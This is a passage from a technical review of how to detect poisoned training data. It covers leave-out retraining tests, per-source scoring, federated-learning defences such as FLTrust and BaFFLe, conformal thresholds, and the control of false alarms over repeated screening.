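where $U$ is the score a model gives to the wrong answer. A regression estimates all the effects together, so every trained model provides information about every case. If only $k$ of $N$ cases matter, the number of models needed grows as $k\log N$ instead of $N$. To limit false accusations, the method gives each case a dummy counterpart that has no influence on training, and it sets the cut-off according to how often the dummies appear harmful.

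The computation required depends heavily on whether the method judges single cases or whole sources. Lin and colleagues trained about 12,500 models from scratch to look for 50 poisoned images among 50,000, and found 54% of them. In another test, they grouped 1.2 million images by web address into 5,025 sources, five of which were poisoned. With about 740 models, each adapted from the main one, they found 78% of the poisoned sources without flagging a clean one.

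### Scoring by source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), apply this kind of grouping before deployment. Their method needs a tamper-proof record of where each case came from, such as the device, user account or firmware version. The defender groups the untrusted data by one of these features, then, for each group, trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted set, the defender discards the group. This takes about one retraining per source, whereas RONI needs at least one per case.

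The averaging example from the first section shows why grouping helps. In a batch of 500, 25 cases lying $3\sigma$ above the true average moved the model about three times as far as chance typically does. If all 25 came from one device and the defender scores that device separately, the expected shift is still about $0.0075\sigma$, but the typical chance shift falls from $0.0022\sigma$ to $0.0005\sigma$ because the 475 honest cases no longer add noise. The ratio therefore rises from about 3 to 15. With the same grouping, the attack with five bad cases, which was undetectable in the full batch, produces a shift nearly seven times the typical chance shift.

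Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated sensors, where some devices sent only poisoned data and the rest sent only honest data. With 1,000 training cases, 200 of them poisoned, the method needed at least 120 trusted cases to be better than no defence. With 280, it removed the poison almost perfectly. The next table shows the final model's accuracy in a related experiment. There were two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

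| Cases per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Scoring by source | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

In the third row, scoring by source did worse than no defence. A mistaken rejection now discards 50 honest cases at once, and mistakes are likely because the threshold is again zero. The method discards a group if removing it improves accuracy by any amount, and removing an honest group will often do so slightly by chance.

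The method also trains both of its models on untrusted data, so unlike the screening loop, it has no trusted baseline. If many devices are compromised, removing one device's data still leaves a badly poisoned model. With 100 cases per device, neither defence improved accuracy once half the devices were compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training on trusted data with and without each source, which is the screening loop applied source by source. They expect this to handle heavy poisoning better but did not test it.

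They also describe a version for defenders who have no trusted data. It trains on half of each source's cases and uses the other half for the quiz. When judging a source, the defender must remove its cases from both halves. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned cases only from training appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the better model's answers didn't match the false labels still in the quiz. When those cases were removed from the quiz too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. A screening system that refills its quiz set from accepted batches could run into the same problem.

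Grouping data by source works best when the poison is concentrated in a few sources. An attacker who opens many accounts, or mixes poison with honest data from the same device, brings back much of the noise that grouping removed. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources were independent and left collusion between sources to future work.

### Comparing predictions, weights and activations

A change in error can hide a great deal of movement. Suppose that $M_0$ makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 quiz cases, and that $M_1$ corrects 40 of them but makes 40 new ones. The error rate has not changed, yet the two models disagree on at least 80 cases. The disagreement score counts all of these:

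$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[M_0(x_j)\neq M_1(x_j)\big].$$

Measuring how often the two models' answers differ requires no labels, so the defender can do it on thousands of recent inputs instead of a small hand-checked set. The larger set is more likely to include an input the attacker cares about, but one changed answer among thousands still won't stand out. Like the structural distance, this measure doesn't distinguish improvements from damage.

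The defender can also compare the models' weights directly, for example by the distance $\lVert w_1-w_0\rVert$. This score doesn't depend on any choice of quiz inputs, and a backdoor has to change the weights somewhere. But distance in weights poorly predicts differences in behaviour. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, can produce a large distance without changing any output. Two separately trained networks may therefore have very different weights but behave almost identically. The comparison is more meaningful if $M_1$ is trained starting from the weights of $M_0$.

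Activations, the responses of a network's internal units to given inputs, are closer to behaviour than weights are. Pawlak and colleagues base their test for continual learning on them. But a backdoor may leave activations almost unchanged on inputs without the trigger, for the same reason that it leaves the error rate unchanged.

### Federated learning: judging updates without seeing the data

In federated learning, many phones or organisations (the "clients") train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data and returns the changes (its "update"), and the server averages the updates. Each update is like an incoming batch whose cases the server can't inspect.

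RONI can be applied directly to client updates in federated learning. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server builds the shared model with and without each client's update, compares the error rates on validation data, and removes the updates that raise the error rate most. If the server always removes a fixed number, it will discard honest updates even when nobody is attacking.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare directions instead of errors. The server collects a small clean "root" dataset and computes an update $g_0$ of its own from it. Each client's update $g_i$ then receives a trust score based on the angle between the two:

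$$TS_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0)\big).$$

An update at 90 degrees or more to the server's counts for nothing. The server rescales the others to the length of $g_0$, so that no client can dominate by sending a huge update, and averages them with their trust scores as weights:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

This method withstood attacks designed to defeat it, using a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples. The error rate on one set of handwritten digits was 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious and working together, the same as for plain averaging with no attack. The root data must be clean and reasonably similar to the clients' data. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset.

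In the 2026 sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust with 1,000 root images. FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% when 30% of clients were malicious, and from 31.3% to 4.0% when 50% were, without a measurable loss of clean accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. There were ten clients, only the network's last layer was trained, and the attackers poisoned their data without trying to get around the defence.

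FLTrust gave no protection when every client was malicious. The formula suggests this is because dividing by the sum of the trust scores makes them relative, so ten clients with scores of 0.1 have the same influence as ten with scores of 1. The method weights each client but has no alarm threshold for rejecting a whole round. Adding one would require setting a minimum for the scores before the division.

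*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) accepts or rejects whole rounds. It compares each new shared model with its predecessor, class by class. For each class, it records changes in how often the model assigns members to other classes and how often it assigns non-members to that class. An outlier measure then compares these changes with those between recently accepted models. The threshold is the average outlier value of the latest accepted updates. Ten randomly chosen clients run the check on their private data, and the server rejects the model if enough of them flag it.

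The main test used a backdoor that made an image classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The clients doing the checking had no such images, but they could still detect the attack because planting the backdoor had changed the error rates of ordinary classes. The method thus relies on a side effect, which an attacker could avoid by preserving the error rate of each class on the data used for checking. For this reason, Andreina and colleagues use private client data that the attacker can't see.

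With 20 recent models as the reference and five objections needed to reject an update, client voting gave false alarms on 2–3% of clean updates, compared with 11–19% when the server checked alone. Both arrangements caught all the standard attacks. When attackers tailored their updates to pass the check, the server alone missed a third of them in two of three set-ups, while the server and clients together missed none. Each set-up included only a few attacks, so these miss rates are rough.

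The method was also sensitive to its settings. On a dataset of handwritten characters, every version missed every attack when the reference was ten recent models and caught every attack when it was 20. An operator without known attacks to test on could not have told that ten was too few.

### Two runs on the same data also differ

Every score that compares two trained neural networks includes the training noise mentioned earlier, which comes from random starting weights, the random order of the data, and some software that gives slightly different results even with identical settings. In an experiment by Suciu and colleagues, the attacker had the victim's exact data and algorithm, yet the same attacks succeeded 78% of the time on the attacker's copy of the image classifier and 74% on the victim's. The researchers traced the difference to the software, which did not process the images in a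 fixed order.

Suppose that the score is a change in error, and that repeated training on the same data makes the error rate vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$. If the defender trains each model $R$ times and compares the averages, the score of a clean batch has a variance of roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ reflects the ordinary differences between clean batches. The factor of 2 is there because both models are noisy. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 0.3 percentage points, a single pair of runs differs by about 0.4 points through training noise alone, enough to hide poison that costs the model 0.2. Training each model four times halves this noise and quadruples the bill. It does nothing about $\sigma_{\text{data}}$.

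Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but $M_0$ and $M_1$ still follow different training paths because adding a batch changes which cases the network sees together and in what order. A useful check is to train $M_0$ twice on the trusted set and compute the discrepancy score between the two copies. If scores of that size are common, a threshold below them will mostly flag noise.

### How well the batch fits the trusted model

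The defender can avoid retraining noise by not retraining. A fit score runs the batch through $M_0$ and measures how badly the model predicts it, for instance by the average

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P_{M_0}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label that came with input $x_i$. A label the model considers unlikely contributes a large value. The whole computation takes one pass over the batch, which makes it by far the cheapest of the four options. It works well against crude tampering such as random labels.

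This test can miss harmful cases that fit the model. Duplicates of genuine cases pass it, just as they pass the conflict measure. Poisoned cases can also carry labels that an independent checker would accept. In their malware experiments, Suciu and colleagues submitted poisoned Android apps to VirusTotal. For 11,847 of these apps, VirusTotal had rated the originals harmless, and it gave 89% of the poisoned versions the same rating.

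Honest data can also fit badly. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave their honest clients the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, so that training could still improve it. That model classified 97.7% of the general evaluation images correctly but only 90.3% of the clients' training images. A fit threshold based on the general images could have flagged honest clients whose data was most useful for training the model.

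## How is the alarm threshold set for one batch?

A discrepancy score is hard to interpret until the defender knows what scores clean batches get. For most models the defender has to measure these by experiment, but when the model is a simple average, a short calculation is enough.

### A threshold from a formula

Suppose again that the model is the average of one measurement with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that all cases are independent. The trusted average $\bar{x}_T$ has variance $\sigma^2/N$ and the batch average $\bar{x}_B$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two averages come from separate data, so the variance of their difference is the sum:

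$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_T)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=\sigma^2\,\frac{N+n}{nN}.$$

Adding the batch moves the model by $n/(N+n)$ times this difference. Multiplying the variance by the square of that fraction gives the variance of the shift:

$$\left(\frac{n}{N+n}\right)^2\sigma^2\,\frac{N+n}{nN}=\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{N(N+n)}.$$

Alsuwat and colleagues used 12,000 trusted cases and a batch of 2,000 in their long-duration tests. With these sizes, the standard deviation of the shift is $0.00345\sigma$. The shift is very nearly normal for samples this large, and a normal variable falls more than 2.576 standard deviations from its mean 1% of the time. A threshold of $2.576\times0.00345\sigma\approx0.0089\sigma$ in both directions therefore gives a false alarm on 1% of clean batches.

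We can use the same numbers to work out how much poison the test can detect. Each bad case $3\sigma$ above the true average raises the combined average by $3\sigma/14{,}000$. About 41 such cases bring the expected shift up to the threshold, which gives roughly an even chance of an alarm, and about 62 give a 90% chance. In a batch of 500, about 20 give an even chance, but they make up 4% of the batch instead of 2%.

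The threshold holds only for these values of $N$ and $n$. If the trusted set grows to 20,000 and the defender keeps the old threshold, a batch needs about 65 bad cases to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm.

### Calibrating on clean batches

Neural networks and most other models have no such formula. The defender could score some clean batches and set the threshold a few standard deviations above the typical score, but this works well only if the scores are roughly normally distributed. When Barreno and colleagues rejected emails more than three standard deviations worse than the median, they lost about 3% of clean messages, compared with the 0.1% or so expected under a normal distribution.

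Ranking the scores avoids any assumption about their distribution. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Learn the trusted model from $N$ validated cases.
2. Take $m$ other clean batches, each of the same size as the incoming batch, that the trusted model has never seen.
3. Add each clean batch separately to the trusted set, train a combined model and record its discrepancy score $s_i$.
4. Score the incoming batch in the same way to get $s$.
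5. Compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{m+1}$$

and flag the batch if $p$ is at or below the chosen level, such as 0.05.

If the incoming batch is clean, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ scores. The chance that it ranks highest is therefore $1/(m+1)$, which is also the smallest possible value of $p$. A 5% test needs at least 19 clean batches, because $1/20=0.05$, and a 1% test needs at least 99. With fewer clean batches, no score, however high, can trigger an alarm at that level.

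The argument requires the clean batches and the incoming batch to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent batches from one stable source satisfy this. Batches from different suppliers may not, and batches from different months may not either, because a source can change over time.

Calibration also requires a lot of data, since 99 batches of 2,000 amount to 198,000 clean cases on top of the trusted set. A defender with only 12,000 cases might instead hold out 2,000 at random, train on the other 10,000, and repeat this many times. The held-out batches would then overlap, so the ranking guarantee would no longer be exact. The smaller trusted set would also inflate the scores. In the averaging example, the standard deviation of the shift rises from $0.00345\sigma$ to $0.00408\sigma$. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms then gives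 about 0.2% if the defender screens the incoming batch against a model trained on all 12,000 cases, and it lets more poison through. Screening against a model trained on 10,000 cases would keep the scores comparable.

Even with perfect exchangeability, the false-alarm rate matches the intended rate only on average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines how far the rate for a single calibration set can differ from that average. The paper studies individual cases, but the same argument applies to batches. If the threshold is the highest of $m$ clean scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds $r$ with probability $(1-r)^m$. With 19 clean batches, there is a 14% chance that a "5%" test has a true false-alarm rate above 10%. The table shows how many clean batches a defender needs to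 be 90% sure that the true rate is no higher than intended.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Minimum number of clean batches | Number needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |

Bates and colleagues also give a correction for defenders with more calibration data. With 1,000 clean scores and the same 90% confidence, it raises a $p$ of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Ranking cases instead of batches

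A defender who can't set aside dozens of clean batches could rank single cases instead. Each case in the incoming batch gets its own $p$ from a set of clean cases. Fisher's method, the standard way to combine these values into a single test, adds up $-2\log p$ over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's method, used this way, gives far too many false alarms. The method assumes independent values, but all the cases are ranked against the same clean set, so any peculiarity of that set pushes all their values in the same direction. For large samples, a 5% test flags about 12% of clean batches on average if the batch is as big as the clean set. If the batch is three times as big, the test flags 20.5% on average, and at least 71.7% for the worst tenth of clean sets. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected version that brings the average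 false alarm rate back to 5%.

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) builds the shared clean set into its tests. In the paper, a buyer wants data from several suppliers and tolerates a certain share of foreign cases from each. One test counts the cases whose $p$ is above a cutoff. With a batch of 40, a tolerance of 10% and the paper's cutoff, about 32 cases should be above the cutoff, and a much lower count suggests that the supplier exceeds the tolerance.

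They tested this on retinal photographs from ten simulated suppliers, using only 100 clean images, 40 of them for the ranking. The test identified 91% of the suppliers with any contamination. When the buyer tolerated up to 20% contamination, the test identified 70% of the suppliers above that limit. On average, about half of each supplier's data was contaminated, which is far more than most poisoners would need. The method is also meant for honest suppliers whose data happen to differ. Poisoned examples that look ordinary individually would get ordinary ranks, as they do with any fit score.

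### Comparing prediction sets

Ranks can also show whether two models disagree by more than chance. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, call their version the Conformal Separability Test. It uses one dataset known to be clean and one under suspicion, and judges a single input $x$ at a time. For each possible label $y$, the defender computes a rank $p_{\text{clean}}(y)$ for how well the pair $(x,y)$ fits the clean data, and a rank $p_{\text{suspect}}(y)$ for the suspect data. The labels with a rank above some level $\epsilon$ form a prediction set for each dataset. The defender treats the input as poisoned if the two sets have no label in common, which happens when

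$$\max_y\ \min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(y),\,p_{\text{suspect}}(y)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

A backdoor might make a model label any plane with a small magenta square as an airliner. For a fighter jet with the square, the clean set might contain only "fighter" and the suspect set only "airliner", so the test would flag the picture.

For a clean input, each set omits the true label with probability at most $\epsilon$. If the two datasets are independent, the chance that the sets share no label is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, or 9.75% for $\epsilon=0.05$. In batch screening the datasets aren't independent, because both contain the trusted set. Adding the two error probabilities gives an upper limit of $2\epsilon$, or 10%, which holds without independence.

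Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that every effective attack is detectable. This offers limited reassurance because they count an attack as effective only if the attacker's label is missing from the clean set and is the only label in the suspect set, which means the two sets can't overlap.

Their experiments are better evidence. They planted a patch backdoor in a set of small photographs and a set of traffic signs, and tested 500 clean and 500 poisoned inputs that neither model had seen. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and the heaviest poisoning, the test missed 1.4% of the poisoned photographs and 1.7% of the poisoned signs, and raised false alarms on 1.6% of the clean photographs and none of the clean signs. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.01 made no difference for the photographs. For the signs, it raised the share of poisoned inputs missed to 14.3% and could not reduce false alarms, which were already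 at zero.

To test a batch, a defender needs inputs that contain the trigger. The researchers supplied these themselves, but the poisoned cases in the batch also contain the trigger, so a defender could train on one half of the batch, test the other half, and then swap. At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, about 32 inputs in a clean batch of 2,000 would look suspicious. Twenty poisoned cases might raise the count to about 52. The defender would still need a threshold for that count, and could get one by ranking the batch's count against the counts from clean batches.

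This wouldn't work against an attack called Witches' Brew, which slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image that never appears in the batch. Esfandiari and colleagues missed 9% of these attacks, with 3% false alarms, but they knew which image to test.

### Why most flagged batches may be clean

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 batches are poisoned, and that the test catches 90% of poisoned batches and flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 9 poisoned batches and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only 15% of the flagged batches are poisoned. In general, if a share $\pi$ of batches is poisoned, the test detects a share $d$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, Bayes' theorem gives

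$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more here than improving detection. If the test caught all ten poisoned batches, the share of flags that are genuine would rise only to 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching nine would raise it to 48%. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%, and calibrating the threshold to that rate takes at least 109 clean batches.

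In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about programs that look for intrusions in computer logs. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a program that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000. He expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all. He noted that burglars had long known to tackle alarm systems in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms.

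Unnecessary reviews are less of a problem in batch screening because there are far fewer batches than log records. Fifty of them in 1,000 batches may be manageable. Only one of the roughly 941 accepted batches is poisoned, but it is now part of the trusted set.

### Weighing false alarms against missed batches

Whether 50 unnecessary reviews are too many depends on the cost of the misses that screening prevents. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, including the delay to clean data, and $C_M$ the extra cost of accepting a poisoned batch instead of catching it. In the example above, screening prevents nine misses and causes about 50 false alarms. Ignoring the cost of running the test, screening is worthwhile if $C_M$ is more than about 5.5 times $C_F$.

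The same reasoning gives the best threshold. Let $f_0(s)$ be the probability density of the score for clean batches and $f_1(s)$ the density for poisoned ones. The expected cost per batch is

$$(1-\pi)\,C_F\int_\tau^\infty f_0(s)\,ds+\pi\,C_M\int_{-\infty}^{\tau} f_1(s)\,ds.$$

Raising $\tau$ slightly saves false alarms at a rate of $(1-\pi)C_F f_0(\tau)$ and adds misses at a rate of $\pi C_M f_1(\tau)$. If higher scores always make poisoning more likely, the cost is lowest where the two rates are equal:

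$$\frac{f_1(\tau)}{f_0(\tau)}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}.$$

The defender should flag a batch when its probability of being poisoned exceeds $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$, where $C_F$ is the loss from a false alarm and $C_M$ is the loss from a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, so it can be sensible to review a batch that is almost certainly clean.

For the averaging example, suppose that an attack pushes the average upward by an expected amount $\mu$, and that $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the chance shift. Both densities are then approximately normal with the same spread, and the equation has the solution

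$$\tau=\frac{\mu}{2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}.$$

The table applies this to 12,000 trusted cases and batches of 2,000, where 1% of batches are poisoned and each poisoned batch contains 60 cases that are $3\sigma$ too high.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Share of poisoned batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.0086\sigma$ | 0.7% | 10.6% |
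| 100 | $0.0064\sigma$ | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | $0.0043\sigma$ | 10.7% | 0.7% |

The 1% threshold of $0.0089\sigma$ from the start of the section is the best choice here only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Many operators would consider a miss much more than seven times as bad, so a conventional significance level can be a poor choice even with perfect calibration.

As Axelsson points out, finding the optimal threshold requires knowing both the normal distribution and the distribution under attack, which the attacker controls. If this attacker used 30 bad cases instead of 60, the best threshold for a cost ratio of 100 would fall by half, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 3% to 18%. Defenders seldom know $\pi$ either. It is more practical to choose a false-alarm rate reviewers can handle, calculate the smallest attack the test would then reliably detect, and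 decide whether the damage from anything smaller is acceptable.

Some filters for single cases depend even more directly on a guess about the attack, because they assume a certain share of poison and remove that many of the most suspicious cases. According to *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), their performance is very sensitive to this guess because clean and poisoned scores often overlap. *ASSET* instead sets its cutoff from the observed scores, with the help of a small clean dataset.

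### Five thresholds from one clean task

The continual-learning defence by Pawlak and colleagues shows how much the choice of threshold can matter for the same score. After training on a new task, the defender averages the network's internal responses to the task's data at each layer and measures how far each average has moved since before the training. The running total of these movements, from the first layer to the last, forms a rising curve. The score is the angle of the straight line between the curve's two ends, and a steeper line means the network has changed more.

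Pawlak and colleagues compared five ways of setting a threshold from the angles in their repeated runs on one clean task, using blurred images as poison. The interquartile range in the table is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Threshold | False alarms on clean tasks | Attacks caught when all classes are blurred | Attacks caught when half the classes are blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
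| Maximum plus interquartile range | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Maximum | 2.2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 2.2% | 85% | 70% |
| Maximum minus interquartile range | 8.9% | 95% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

The strictest threshold works well against attacks that blur every class but misses four out of five attacks that blur only half the classes. The half-class attacks do more damage to later learning, so a defender who tuned the threshold on attacks that blur every class would miss most of the more damaging ones.

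Pawlak and colleagues prefer the 90th percentile, which had the best overall accuracy, but the evidence that it beats the maximum is weak. They describe the test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, whereas the published percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, or 31% poisoned. If those counts are right, the 90th percentile caught one more attack than the maximum in one column and two more in the other. A false-alarm rate of 2.2% would be one task in 45, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 12%.

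The mix of clean and poisoned tasks also affects what share of alarms are genuine. With the threshold at the 75th percentile and fully blurred tasks, 19 of 28 alarms were genuine. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, the same error rates would make about 29% of alarms genuine, compared with 77% for a threshold at the 90th percentile.

The 75th-percentile threshold flagged 20% of the clean tasks, compared with the roughly 25% expected if clean tasks varied no more than the repeated runs of a single task. The rate was probably this low because all the clean tasks were groups of ten classes from the same image collection. A threshold based on a single task could easily be too low for new ones, especially in a stream with more varied tasks. Ranking a new task against many different clean ones would give a safer threshold.

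### When privacy noise looks like poison

TorMentor, a system that lets several parties train a shared model anonymously, shows what can happen when nobody checks the threshold against clean scores. *Dancing in the Dark* (Fung, Grant and colleagues, 2018) builds the system around a version of RONI for client updates. The server periodically tests an update from every client and adds the increase in error to that client's running total. Once the total passes a limit, the client has to solve harder computational puzzles before it can contribute again, which slows it down.

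Clients can also protect their data by adding random noise to their updates. A privacy parameter sets the amount of noise, with lower values adding more. Fung and colleagues trained a model to predict missed credit card payments, using only honest clients and a RONI limit of 0.5%. When the privacy parameter was 5, training succeeded in 480 seconds. When it was 1, the server flagged every client and training never converged.

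The limit had stayed the same while the clean distribution changed. Noisier updates are more likely to worsen the model, and the running total accumulates the errors. If noise gave each check a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the total after 25 independent checks would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is as large as the limit.

Calibrating on honest clients with the same amount of noise would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also raise the limit and let more poison through. This is difficult in TorMentor because each client chooses its own privacy level and doesn't reveal it to the server. The server therefore can't tell which clean distribution applies to a client, and an honest client that wants strong privacy can look just like an attacker.

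## What happens to false alarms when every batch is tested?

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable for one batch, but the screening loop repeats the test on every batch that arrives. If the scores are independent, the chance that 30 clean batches all pass is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. The defender therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. For $m$ clean batches and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance is

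$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

The average run length, which is the mean number of clean batches between one false alarm and the next, is $1/\alpha$ for independent scores, or 20 batches at $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 at $\alpha = 1\%$. Individual waits vary a lot. At 5%, about half end within 14 batches, and one in five lasts longer than 31.

### Scores that share a trusted set

Successive scores are often not independent, because the defender compares every batch with the same trusted data. In the averaging example, a trusted average that happens to be too low makes every later clean batch look too high. If two batches of $n$ cases are both compared with the same $N$ trusted cases, the correlation between the two differences is $n/(N+n)$. For batches of 2,000 and a trusted set of 12,000, the correlation is one-seventh.

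When successive batches are compared with the same calibration set, their $p$-values are not independent, as with single cases. The smallest calibration set that allows a 5% test has 19 clean batches, and the test flags any batch that scores higher than all of them. The next 30 clean batches all pass if the highest of the 49 scores is among the original 19, which has a probability of 19/49, or 39%.

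The expected number of false alarms is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one is then 61% instead of 79%, because the alarms are concentrated among defenders with unlucky calibration sets. The average run length is also no longer a useful summary. The chance of no false alarm in the first $t$ clean batches is $19/(19+t)$, which falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite, even though half of all defenders have had a false alarm by the nineteenth batch.

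Ranking each batch against all earlier ones, including those just screened, removes the dependence. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses a growing calibration set of this kind to obtain independent $p$-values for clean cases. In the averaging example, the correlation between successive differences is likewise exactly zero if every batch joins the trusted set before the next comparison. But any poison the test misses also joins the set.

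### Thirty clean days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms that drift detectors raised over 30 simulated days. Drift detectors warn an operator when incoming data no longer resemble a reference set. They compare the data directly instead of comparing models, but like screening, they repeat the test on every batch. Singh drew each day's batch at random from a census dataset with 14 features, so there was no drift and every alarm was false. Singh repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

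One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of the batch in each bin, $b_j$, with the share of the reference set, $r_j$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (b_j-r_j)\ln\frac{b_j}{r_j}.$$

Singh used ten bins and the usual limit of 0.2.

| Cases per day | Clean days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
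| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Most of these alarms occur because the limit is not adjusted for batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, the PSI of one feature in a clean batch of $n$ cases averages roughly $9/n$. For 50 cases the average is 0.18, so chance alone puts a single feature above 0.2 on about a third of days, and there are 14 features. A correction for repeated testing would not fix this, because the limit is already too low on the first day. With 200 cases, 1.6 alarms in 30 days is a false-alarm rate of about 5% per day, and the problem is the gradual accumulation described above.

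A detector with few false alarms can still miss real shifts. With 200 cases a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, averaged 0.2 false-alarm days. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, the test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, compared with 84% for PSI. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, also had few false alarms but detected none of the shifts.

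### Dividing the error budget

The simplest remedy is to cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at $\alpha$ and divide $\alpha$ among the batches. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) mentions the scheme $\alpha_i=\alpha\,2^{-i}$, which tests each batch at half the level of the previous one. The levels add up to $\alpha$, so the cap holds however the scores depend on one another.

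Javanmard and Montanari point out that later detections become very unlikely. Suppose the false-alarm budget is 5% and each poisoned batch contains 62 bad cases among 2,000, which is the attack that a test of the batch average at the 1% level caught 90% of the time. If the trusted set stays at 12,000 cases, the test catches this attack 95% of the time in the first batch, 42% in the tenth and 5% in the twentieth. Calibration by ranking becomes impractical even sooner, because testing the tenth batch at its level of about 0.005% would require more than 20,000 clean batches.

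A defender who knows there will be only 30 batches can divide the 5% false-alarm budget equally among them, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each batch is then tested at one-thirtieth of 5%, and the chance of catching the same attack is 76% whichever batch it is in. Calibration needs 599 clean batches.

Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction across the 14 features, but not across the 30 days. The tables for clean days show identical figures with and without the correction, for all three tests and at every batch size, although Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036. The loss of sensitivity that Singh describes can't be checked against the table of detection rates, which covers only the uncorrected tests.

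### Limiting the share of flags that are false

Reviewers examine flagged batches anyway, so a defender may accept some false alarms if enough of the flags are genuine. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Online methods keep this rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ while deciding on each batch as it arrives.

Javanmard and Montanari introduced a family of such rules called LORD, which allow more error after each flag. Lu and colleagues give the formula for a later version, LORD++. It requires a decreasing sequence $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ that adds up to 1 and a starting allowance $w_0$ no larger than $\alpha$. If earlier flags occurred at batches $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$, the level for batch $t$ is

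$$\alpha_t=w_0\gamma_t+(\alpha-w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1}+\alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

leaving out the terms for flags that have not happened yet. The levels used so far never add up to more than $\alpha$ times the number of flags, or $\alpha$ if there are none. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, derives the rule from this constraint. The sum of the levels is an estimate of how many clean batches the test has flagged, and it errs on the high side because some of the batches may be poisoned.

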